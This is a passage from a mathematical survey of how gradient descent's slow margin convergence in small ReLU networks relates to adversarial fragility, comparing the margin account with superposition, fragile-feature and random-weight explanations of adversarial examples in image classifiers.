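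Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, give a second example. Their inputs −1 and 1 are positive and 0 is negative, so no linear classifier separates them. They train

N(x) = max(0, wx + b) + max(0, −wx + b) + g

with the logistic loss. If |w| stays above |b| during training, the network converges in direction to 2|x| − 1. Its boundary points, −1/2 and 1/2, lie halfway between the classes.

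### Why the boundary moves so slowly

In the two-example problem, each neuron eventually becomes active on one example only. Write q_1 = w_1 + b_1 for the output at x = 1, and q_2 = b_2 − w_2 for minus the output at x = −1. One step of gradient descent then

- adds ½ηe^(−q_1) to both w_1 and b_1;
- adds ½ηe^(−q_2) to b_2 and subtracts the same amount from w_2.

So w_1 − b_1 and w_2 + b_2 never change again. Each q grows by ηe^(−q) per step, so e^q grows by about η. After t steps both q's are close to ln(ηt), and the gap between them tends to zero.

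The boundary is the point where the two neurons cancel:

x* = (b_2 − b_1)/(w_1 − w_2).

Rewriting this in terms of the q's and the two constants gives, for large t,

x* ≈ C/(ln(ηt) + D),

where C = ½(w_1 − b_1 + w_2 + b_2) and D = ½(w_1 − b_1 − w_2 − b_2). The numerator keeps a value that the starting parameters determine, so the error shrinks only because the weights grow, and they grow logarithmically. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that the error is of order 1/ln t, and no smaller, for step sizes up to 0.5 and almost every starting point with a loss below 1/2. The exceptions are starting points with C = 0.

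Halving such an error requires doubling ln t, which means roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The table shows the results of running the update rules from w_1 = 2.8, w_2 = −0.4 and zero biases, with η = 0.05.

| Steps | Training loss | Boundary x* | Smallest boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 1 |
| 600 | 0.027 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 20,000 | 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
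| 20 million | 10^(−6) | 0.078 | 0.92 |
| 20 trillion | 10^(−12) | 0.041 | 0.96 |

The network starts with the best possible boundary because both biases are zero, but training then makes the boundary worse. The negative example has the smaller output at the start, so training changes its neuron more strongly, and b_2 rises faster than b_1. Once the two outputs are nearly equal, the boundary starts moving back, but even after 20 trillion steps it has not returned to its starting position.

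The error of a linear classifier wx + b falls much faster on these two examples, like 1/(t ln t). Both examples update both w and b, so no combination of w and b stays at its starting value. The ReLU network is slower because each neuron stops receiving updates from one of the examples.

Also training the output weights makes convergence even slower. Each output is a product of two layers, so the hidden weights need to grow only like √(ln t), while w_1 − b_1 and w_2 + b_2 stay constant as before. The same calculation then gives an error of order 1/√(ln t), so halving the error requires raising the number of steps to roughly the fourth power.

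In the three-point problem the delay doesn't depend on the starting point. Nguyen and colleagues show that after t steps of constant size η the output is close to

(2|x| − 1) ln(ηt) + (1 − |x|) ln 3.

Setting this to zero puts the boundary at about |x| = 1/2 − (ln 3)/(4 ln(ηt)). At ηt = 1,000 the boundary is at |x| = 0.46, and its gap to 1/2 again halves each time ηt is squared.

### How much robustness the delay costs

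Smorodinsky and colleagues ran gradient descent 10,000 times with η = 0.05. They started the biases at zero and drew the weights from a normal distribution with variance 2 (the standard He initialisation). The loss became small only in the 2,368 runs where the weights started with the right signs (w_1 > 0 and w_2 < 0). In all of these runs, b_2 − b_1 settled near its predicted limit, mostly within a few hundred thousand steps.

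In about 10% of the successful runs, the limit was at least 1 in absolute value. In those runs, w_1 − w_2 must reach about 100 to bring the boundary within 0.01 of the optimum, which would take well over 10^40 steps.

They also prove a lower bound on the error that holds from step 7/η onwards, for starting weights w_1 between 2.7 and 3 and w_2 between −0.5 and 0. They note that He initialisation falls in this range with constant probability, but that probability is only about 0.15%. The bound is also loose. At ηt = 1,000 it guarantees an error of at least 0.015, compared with 0.14 in the table. The simulations are therefore better evidence of what usually happens.

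A typical successful run has a boundary distance of about 0.95 after 20,000 steps, where the maximum is 1. This follows from the distribution that Smorodinsky and colleagues derive, in which the median of |C| is about 0.38. They call the convergence prohibitively slow, which is true for anyone who needs the last percent of robustness. They also expect larger networks to converge no faster, since the same two-neuron dynamics could arise inside them. That is plausible but unproven, and the shortfall in boundary distance could be larger or smaller in those networks.

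### Faster methods and their risks

Soudry and colleagues had already shown a logarithmic rate for linear classifiers. For almost every separable dataset, the direction of w approaches the maximum-margin direction with an error of order 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. The reason is similar. The part of w along the maximum-margin direction grows like log t, while the rest stays bounded. The loss may therefore have to become exponentially small before the direction is accurate.

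Changing the loss helps little. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson et al., 2018) gives an example where the loss falls off like e^(−u^ν) for some ν > 1, where u is the size of the output when its sign is correct. The gap to the best margin is then proportional to 1/(ν log t), so a steeper loss improves only the constant factor.

Changing the step size makes the margin converge much faster. Normalised gradient descent, which Nacson and colleagues also proposed, divides each gradient by the current loss. The steps no longer shrink as the loss falls, so the length of w grows in proportion to t and the bounded remainder becomes a smaller and smaller part of w. In *Achieving Margin Maximization Exponentially Fast via Progressive Norm Rescaling* (2023), Wang, Min and Wu credit Ji and Telgarsky with proving that the gap to the best margin then shrinks like 1/t. Wang, Min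 and Wu's own method repeatedly enlarges the weights by rescaling them, and closes the gap exponentially fast. All these rates are for linear classifiers.

Normalisation would also work in the two-neuron network once each neuron is active only on its own example. Each q would then grow by about η per step, and with a moderate step size the error would fall like 1/t. Before that point, a large step can leave a ReLU neuron inactive on every training example, after which its gradient is zero and it never recovers. Smorodinsky and colleagues give this as one reason why the benefits may not carry over to ReLU networks. They also note that an accelerated method may not have the same implicit bias. Larger networks have many KKT points, and large steps could lead to a different one.

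Most existing proofs don't cover ReLU networks. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* shows that, for smooth networks and any optimiser, a limiting direction with a positive margin is a KKT direction if the loss goes to zero and the parameters align with the negative gradient. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks* (Cai et al., 2024) proves that the normalised margin converges under gradient descent with large constant steps, again for smooth networks.

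Nguyen and colleagues do analyze ReLU networks, and they find that with some overly large step sizes, both hidden neurons become inactive and the loss stays at ln(27/4) ≈ 1.91. They avoid this with steps proportional to |w|, which grow without limit but never make the neurons inactive. The gain is small, however, since ln(ηt) in the output formula becomes roughly ln t + ln ln t. In a test on the MNIST digits 3 and 5 with 16 hidden neurons and a fixed learning rate, 7 of 30 runs ended with every hidden neuron inactive.

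Large steps can also reach a tiny loss while the boundary is still far from its limit and not robust. Nguyen and colleagues start one run at w = 0.2, b = 0.1 and g = −0.1 with η = 256. The first step raises the loss enormously, and the second brings it down to about 10^(−14). Working through the two steps gives a boundary at |x| ≈ 0.86, only 0.14 from the positive examples, when 0.5 is possible. The gradient is then so small that raising the output at those examples by 0.7 would take about 80 billion more steps.

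### Do the fragility theorems depend on the limit?

The theorems about nearly orthogonal points and clusters also concern KKT points, so slow convergence could in principle weaken them too. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) states that at a finite time t, the parameters point towards an approximate KKT point, which meets the KKT conditions up to two errors. These errors tend to zero as t grows, but the statement doesn't say how fast.

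A network can become fragile before it fully converges. When the training points are nearly orthogonal, adding the perturbation z to a positive example changes the output of a network at the KKT point from 1 to −1 or below. A network close to the KKT direction has almost the same outputs after rescaling, so z flips its labels too. For any given training set, the network therefore becomes fragile after a finite time, but the theorems don't bound that time.

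For exactly orthogonal inputs and no biases, one can avoid the limit. An example is gradient flow from very small weights on the 100 inputs 10·e_i from the section on larger margins, half with each label. Each example changes a neuron's weights only along that example's input. A negative neuron therefore gains weight along the negative examples on which it is active, and loses weight along the positive examples on which it is active until it reaches its kink.

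Once the starting weights are negligible, adding δ times the sum of the negative examples to a positive example lowers its output by about δ times the sum of |N(x_l)| over those 50 negative examples. If all 100 outputs have the same size, δ = 1/50 is enough to bring the output to zero. That is a change of length 1.41, the same bound as at a KKT point. If the outputs differ by up to a factor of two, a change of length 2.83 is enough. The best classifier resists changes up to 7.07. Stopping early doesn't remove the fragility here, and *Feature Averaging* found the same fragility for noisy clusters after finitely many steps.

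Larger starting weights are harder to analyse because their influence fades slowly. Lyu and Li prove that when both layers are trainable, the length of the parameter vector grows only like √(log t). A network that starts with ordinary-sized weights may keep much of its initial direction throughout any practical training run, and the KKT theorems give little information about its boundary during that time.

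### Stopping times in experiments

There is little direct evidence on how training time affects robustness. Lyu and Li found that longer training increased boundary distances, but in one MNIST network it gave little or no extra resistance to some of the larger attacks. Their MNIST runs with a rising learning rate went far beyond ordinary training, reaching a loss below 10^(−800) after 9,000 passes through the data.

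In their experiments on random points, Vardi and colleagues also trained far past the usual stopping point, to a loss of 10^(−30). In the two-neuron network, the error in the boundary is roughly inversely proportional to the logarithm of 1/loss. That logarithm is about 69 at a loss of 10^(−30) and about 7 at 0.001, so stopping at 0.001 would leave roughly ten times the error. If larger networks behave similarly, those experiments describe the limit well but not networks that stop at an ordinary loss. Lyu and Li's results suggest that training longer usually helps somewhat on images, but in the two-neuron network it can also move the boundary the wrong way for the first few hundred steps.

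## How much of the vulnerability of practical networks does this explain?

The margin account explains why gradient flow converges to a fragile one-hidden-layer network when a robust one fits the same clustered data. For deep image classifiers, the evidence is mostly indirect. The account predicts universal perturbations and adversarial examples that transfer between networks, and both occur in practice, but other explanations also predict one or both.

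### Random weights

Vardi and colleagues summarise three results showing that some networks have adversarial examples even before training. Daniely and Shacham (2020) proved this for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues (2021) extended the result to general one-hidden-layer networks, and Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) to a large family of networks of constant depth.

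A rough calculation shows why a small change to the input can bring the output of a random network with one hidden layer to zero. Suppose each of h neurons has a weight vector with independent Gaussian coordinates of variance 1/d, and an output weight chosen at random from 1/√h and −1/√h. At an input of norm √d, the output is typically about 0.7 in size. About half the neurons are active and each weight vector has length about 1, so the gradient of the output also has length about 0.7. If h and d are large, few neurons switch on or off nearby, so a change of length about 1 along the gradient is usually enough to bring the output to zero.

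Such a network even has a universal perturbation. For nearly every input, moving along Σ_j v_j w_j changes the output at a rate of about 1/2, so a step of length 3 in this direction, with the right sign, flips about 95% of labels. A universal perturbation is therefore not evidence that training caused the fragility.

The transfer of attacks between networks is better evidence that training contributes to the vulnerability. Two networks with independent random weights have nearly perpendicular gradients, with a cosine of about 0.04 for 784-pixel inputs, so an attack on one should rarely fool the other. But Szegedy and colleagues found that attacks do transfer between trained networks, which random weights alone cannot explain.

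### Directions that the data do not use

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) trace adversarial examples to the components of the random initial weights that are perpendicular to the low-dimensional subspace containing the training inputs. Training doesn't change these components because the gradient with respect to each weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in the subspace. An attacker can exploit them by moving an input out of the subspace.

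The margin account predicts that changing an input in a direction perpendicular to all the training inputs has no effect on the network's output, because at a KKT point every w_j is a weighted sum of training inputs. In a real run, the weights also contain a random part left from initialization. Its share of the weights shrinks only slowly as the learned part grows, so such a change can still affect the output.

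Smaller starting weights should remove this weakness, and so should weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, the unused part of the weights halves about every 14,000 steps.

### Fragile features that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute the vulnerability to the data. According to *Feature Averaging*, they hold that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that small changes can reverse, and that networks learn these patterns along with sturdier ones. In one experiment, they altered images to make a network predict a wrong label, gave the images that label and trained a new network on them. The new network still classified unaltered images correctly.

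A similar result holds in the cluster model. Let u again be the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones. Suppose each training input is given a random label t = ±1 and shifted by tηu. The new label can be predicted from the input's component along u, but no longer from its cluster. With many more examples than clusters, the difference between the new class averages is close to 2ηu. A linear classifier with this difference as its weight vector labels nearly all unaltered inputs correctly, because the sign of u·x matches their original labels.

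So u is a predictive but fragile feature. The individual cluster centres are robust features, and the fragile one arises only when the network adds them up. *Feature Averaging* conjectures that deep networks do something similar but more complicated, combining many localised, meaningful features into one that is easy to reverse.

We can separate the two explanations by keeping the data fixed and changing the learning method. On orthogonal clusters, the nearest-neighbour rule and polynomial ReLU networks are both accurate and robust, so a classifier for those data need not be fragile. On MNIST, polynomial ReLU networks were more robust than ordinary ones but still easy to fool, which is consistent with both explanations.

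### Many features in few dimensions

A network can represent more features of its inputs than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Each feature is represented by a direction, and these directions cannot all be perpendicular. Because they overlap, a change to one feature also slightly changes the network's measurement of the others, and an attacker can add up many such effects.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, study this in a network with no ReLU. Each input coordinate holds evidence for one of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network compresses the input into h = Ex, which has fewer than k dimensions, and computes a score w_c·h for each class c. To turn class a into class b, the most efficient attack changes the input along

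Eᵀ(w_b − w_a).

Moving in this direction also changes the evidence for classes unrelated to a or b if their directions overlap with w_b − w_a.

For example, a network could represent seven classes with unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle, and use these vectors both to encode the input and to compute the class scores. An input with evidence 1 for one class and 0 for the rest would then be 0.23 from the boundary with a neighbouring class, compared with 0.71 if the seven vectors were perpendicular.

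When Stevinson and colleagues attacked trained networks by projected gradient descent, the attacks had an average cosine of 0.97 with the predicted direction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a cosine of about zero. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in any linear network the gradient of the difference between two class scores is the predicted direction at every input, whether or not features overlap. Their transfer result is more informative, because the success rate of attacks transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks arranged their features more similarly.

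Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When each feature was active on fewer inputs, the networks packed in more features and became easier to attack, except for a dip where pairs of features shared a dimension, pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the packing and, in the comparison they show, cut the average overlap between features by about half.

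In real networks, Gorton and Lewis tested how superposition varies with robustness, but they had no way to change superposition directly and see whether robustness followed. They took versions of ResNet18 that others had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes, and trained sparse autoencoders to rebuild the networks' activations from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis read as less superposition. A network that has stopped using fragile patterns would also have fewer features to reconstruct, so the result fits the explanation of Ilyas and colleagues as well.

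A network can be fragile without superposition, as Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge. Network B from the section on larger margins is fragile even though its weight vectors are perpendicular. Extra width should reduce superposition, but it made almost no difference to fragility in the random-point experiments of Vardi and colleagues.

The two accounts do agree about negative biases. Gorton and Lewis note that a negative bias can suppress small overlaps between features, which protects network A. On orthogonal data, the KKT conditions rule out such biases.

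| Explanation | Where the attack points | What should reduce the fragility |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | A direction that depends on the random draw | Training that replaces the starting weights |
| Unused directions | Away from the subspace of the data | Small starting weights or weight decay |
| Fragile features | Along patterns that predict the label of new inputs | Data without those patterns |
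| Superposition | Along many overlapping feature directions | More dimensions or fewer features |
| Margin maximisation | Along a weighted difference of the classes' training inputs | A different activation or training objective, but not more width |

### Evidence from image classifiers

On nearly orthogonal data, the margin account predicts an attack along the difference of class averages. Taken literally, this prediction does not fit deep networks trained on photographs. The average of thousands of photographs is a smooth blur, but Gorton and Lewis, citing earlier work, note that adversarial perturbations typically look like fine-grained noise.

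This mismatch does not rule out margin maximisation. When inputs are correlated, even a linear classifier with the largest margin may have a weight vector that points in a different direction from the difference of class averages. Take positive examples at (3, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5) and negative ones at (1, −0.5) and (−3, −0.5). The averages differ by (2, 1), mostly along the first coordinate. But the largest-margin classifier has the weight vector (0, 2), so the shortest attack changes only the second coordinate. Fine detail in photographs may be like that second coordinate. If so, the simple form of the prediction fails because the data are not nearly orthogonal.

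The prediction could still hold for the features inside a deep network. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They inserted a narrow layer before the output, with as few as 20 dimensions for CIFAR-100's 100 classes. They report that successful attacks had the structure their account predicts.

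That finding is consistent with both superposition and margin maximisation. Late in training, the output weights of a class often line up with the average of its features, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) called neural collapse. The difference w_b − w_a then points along a difference of class averages, as the margin account would also predict. Under either account, an attack that turns class a into class b must move the features partly along w_b − w_a, because it has to raise the score of b relative to that of a.

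The theory also predicts that fragility grows with the number of clusters per class. On k orthogonal clusters, half with each label, the distance from the data to a class-average network's decision boundary is smaller than the best possible distance by a factor of √(k/2). In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests of *Feature Averaging*, five original classes share each label. If each class forms one cluster, k is 10 and the factor is only 2.2. Those tests did not vary how many classes share a label.

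Attacks on photographs are much smaller than a factor of 2.2 would suggest. The average change in the AlexNet attacks of Szegedy and colleagues was 0.0065 per pixel. If two photographs typically differ by about 0.3 per pixel, a classifier could keep its boundary about 0.15 away from each, which is 23 times the average change in those attacks. Class averaging would need about 1,100 orthogonal clusters to produce such a factor.

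AlexNet also learned from 1,000 separate labels, and finer labels should reduce averaging. Merged classes are therefore unlikely to explain most of its fragility, unless each of the 1,000 classes contains many clusters. MNIST classifiers trained with a separate label for each digit are fragile too.

Studies cited in *Feature Averaging* give some further support to the idea that detailed labels help deep networks. Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) and Li and colleagues (2024) made object classifiers substantially more robust by also training them on labelled parts of objects. But part labels give a network information that class labels lack, so something other than less averaging could explain the gain.

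### Do the results depend on nearly orthogonal data?

The fragility that the theorems establish may be peculiar to nearly orthogonal data. Both proofs require such data, which lets an attacker perturb an input along many directions that barely interfere with one another. For ten clusters, the condition of Frei and colleagues requires cosines below 0.01 between the centres. Raw photographs have much larger cosines. If pixel values have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, two unrelated images have a cosine of about 0.8.

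Frei and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the small perturbations in the 2022 theorem were due to the high dimension of the data. Their own theorem allows more examples than dimensions, but it requires the cluster centres to be nearly orthogonal.

They defend this setting with the argument from the first section, that the optimiser's contribution can be seen only when the classes are well separated. This is a good reason to study separated data, but not to assume that the inputs are nearly orthogonal. The robust network of Vardi and colleagues exists whenever the cosines between inputs stay below some constant smaller than 1, while the fragility theorems cover a much narrower range.

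For one family of strongly correlated data, the KKT formulas do give an answer. Suppose there are k noise-free clusters, half with each label, and every two centres have the same cosine ρ ≥ 0, as if all images shared a background. The biases are trainable. By the KKT formulas, a positive neuron has

w = Σ_+ c_i x_i − Σ_− c_i x_i and b = D, with all c_i ≥ 0,

where D is the sum of the c_i over the positive examples minus their sum over the negative ones. Its pre-activation is

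(ρd + 1)D + (1 − ρ)d·c_i at a positive example x_i,

(ρd + 1)D − (1 − ρ)d·c_i at a negative one.

A negative example can have c_i > 0 only if the neuron's pre-activation on it is at least zero, which requires D > 0. If no negative example has c_i > 0, D is still positive unless the neuron is zero. Every positive neuron is therefore active on the whole positive class and never below its threshold on the negative class. The same holds for negative neurons, with the classes swapped.

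Every neuron is at or above its threshold at every training input, so the network's outputs there match those of a linear classifier. That classifier meets the conditions for the hard-margin support vector machine, so its weight vector is Σ_i y_i x_i / (d(1 − ρ)). The multipliers are also equal within each class. It follows that no neuron switches off between an input and the nearest point on the linear classifier's boundary, so the network's output is also zero at that point.

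Every KKT point on these data therefore has its boundary within √(d(1 − ρ)/k) of each training input. This bound is smaller than half the distance between two centres, √(d(1 − ρ)/2), again by a factor of √(k/2), whatever the value of ρ. For d = 10,000, k = 100 and ρ = 0.8, the boundary is at most 4.5 away, although the network of Vardi and colleagues with one neuron per example still classifies inputs correctly after changes of up to 10.

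A shared background thus doesn't remove the fragility. It even forces every neuron to cover its whole class, at any width and from any starting point. But the calculation assumes equal cosines, and real classes are less regular, since pictures of cats resemble pictures of dogs more than pictures of lorries.

### From the theorems to practical networks

Practical networks differ from the setting of the theorems in other ways. Existing results or a short calculation narrow some of these gaps.

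| Difference | What narrows the gap | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | The margin theorem covers deep homogeneous ReLU networks, and ten labels made ResNet18 more robust than two | The fragility proofs use formulas for one hidden layer; Vardi and colleagues list deeper networks as an open question |
| Convolution | The margin theorem covers convolutional ReLU networks without biases | Whether their KKT points are fragile |
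| Attention | Stevinson and colleagues tested vision transformers | They tested a different account, and attention is generally not homogeneous |
| Normalisation layers | A 2025 extension of the margin theorem covers nearly homogeneous networks with residual connections | Rescaling the weights just before a normalisation layer leaves the output unchanged, so their norm has a different role |
| Weight decay | On orthogonal inputs, the bias-free argument still works (see below) | Biases, and decay too strong for the network to fit the data |
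| Finite training | *Feature Averaging* proves fragility after finitely many steps | Ordinary starting weights and trainable output weights |
| Correlated clusters | The calculation for equal cosines | Unequal cosines and noise |
| Many classes | With one label per cluster, gradient descent finds a robust network | Classes that each contain several clusters |
| Other ways to measure a perturbation | The class-average attack can also be small in every pixel (see below) | Proofs for all KKT points in other norms |

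With weight decay of strength δ, training minimises the summed loss plus (δ/2)‖θ‖². Wherever the gradient of this total is zero, the exponential loss gives

θ = Σ_i (e^(−q_i)/δ) y_i ∇_θ N(x_i).

This is the KKT formula with λ_i = e^(−q_i)/δ, and it holds at a finite size of θ. The main difference is that every example now has a positive multiplier, which is tiny if its q_i is large.

The earlier argument therefore still applies to the 100 orthogonal inputs and a network without biases, and the bound of 1.41 on the distance to the decision boundary holds if all outputs have the same size. So weight decay removes the random weight components left in unused directions, but not this kind of vulnerability.

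Many attacks on images limit the largest change to any pixel instead of the Euclidean length of the change. As an example, consider 100 orthogonal centres, half with each label, whose coordinates are all +1 or −1 in irregular patterns. Starting from a centre, a change of about 0.125 to every coordinate can reach the boundary of the class-average classifier, while the nearest-centre rule keeps the same label if no coordinate changes by as much as 1. The nearest-centre rule therefore tolerates changes about 8 times as large, compared with about 7 times for Euclidean length.
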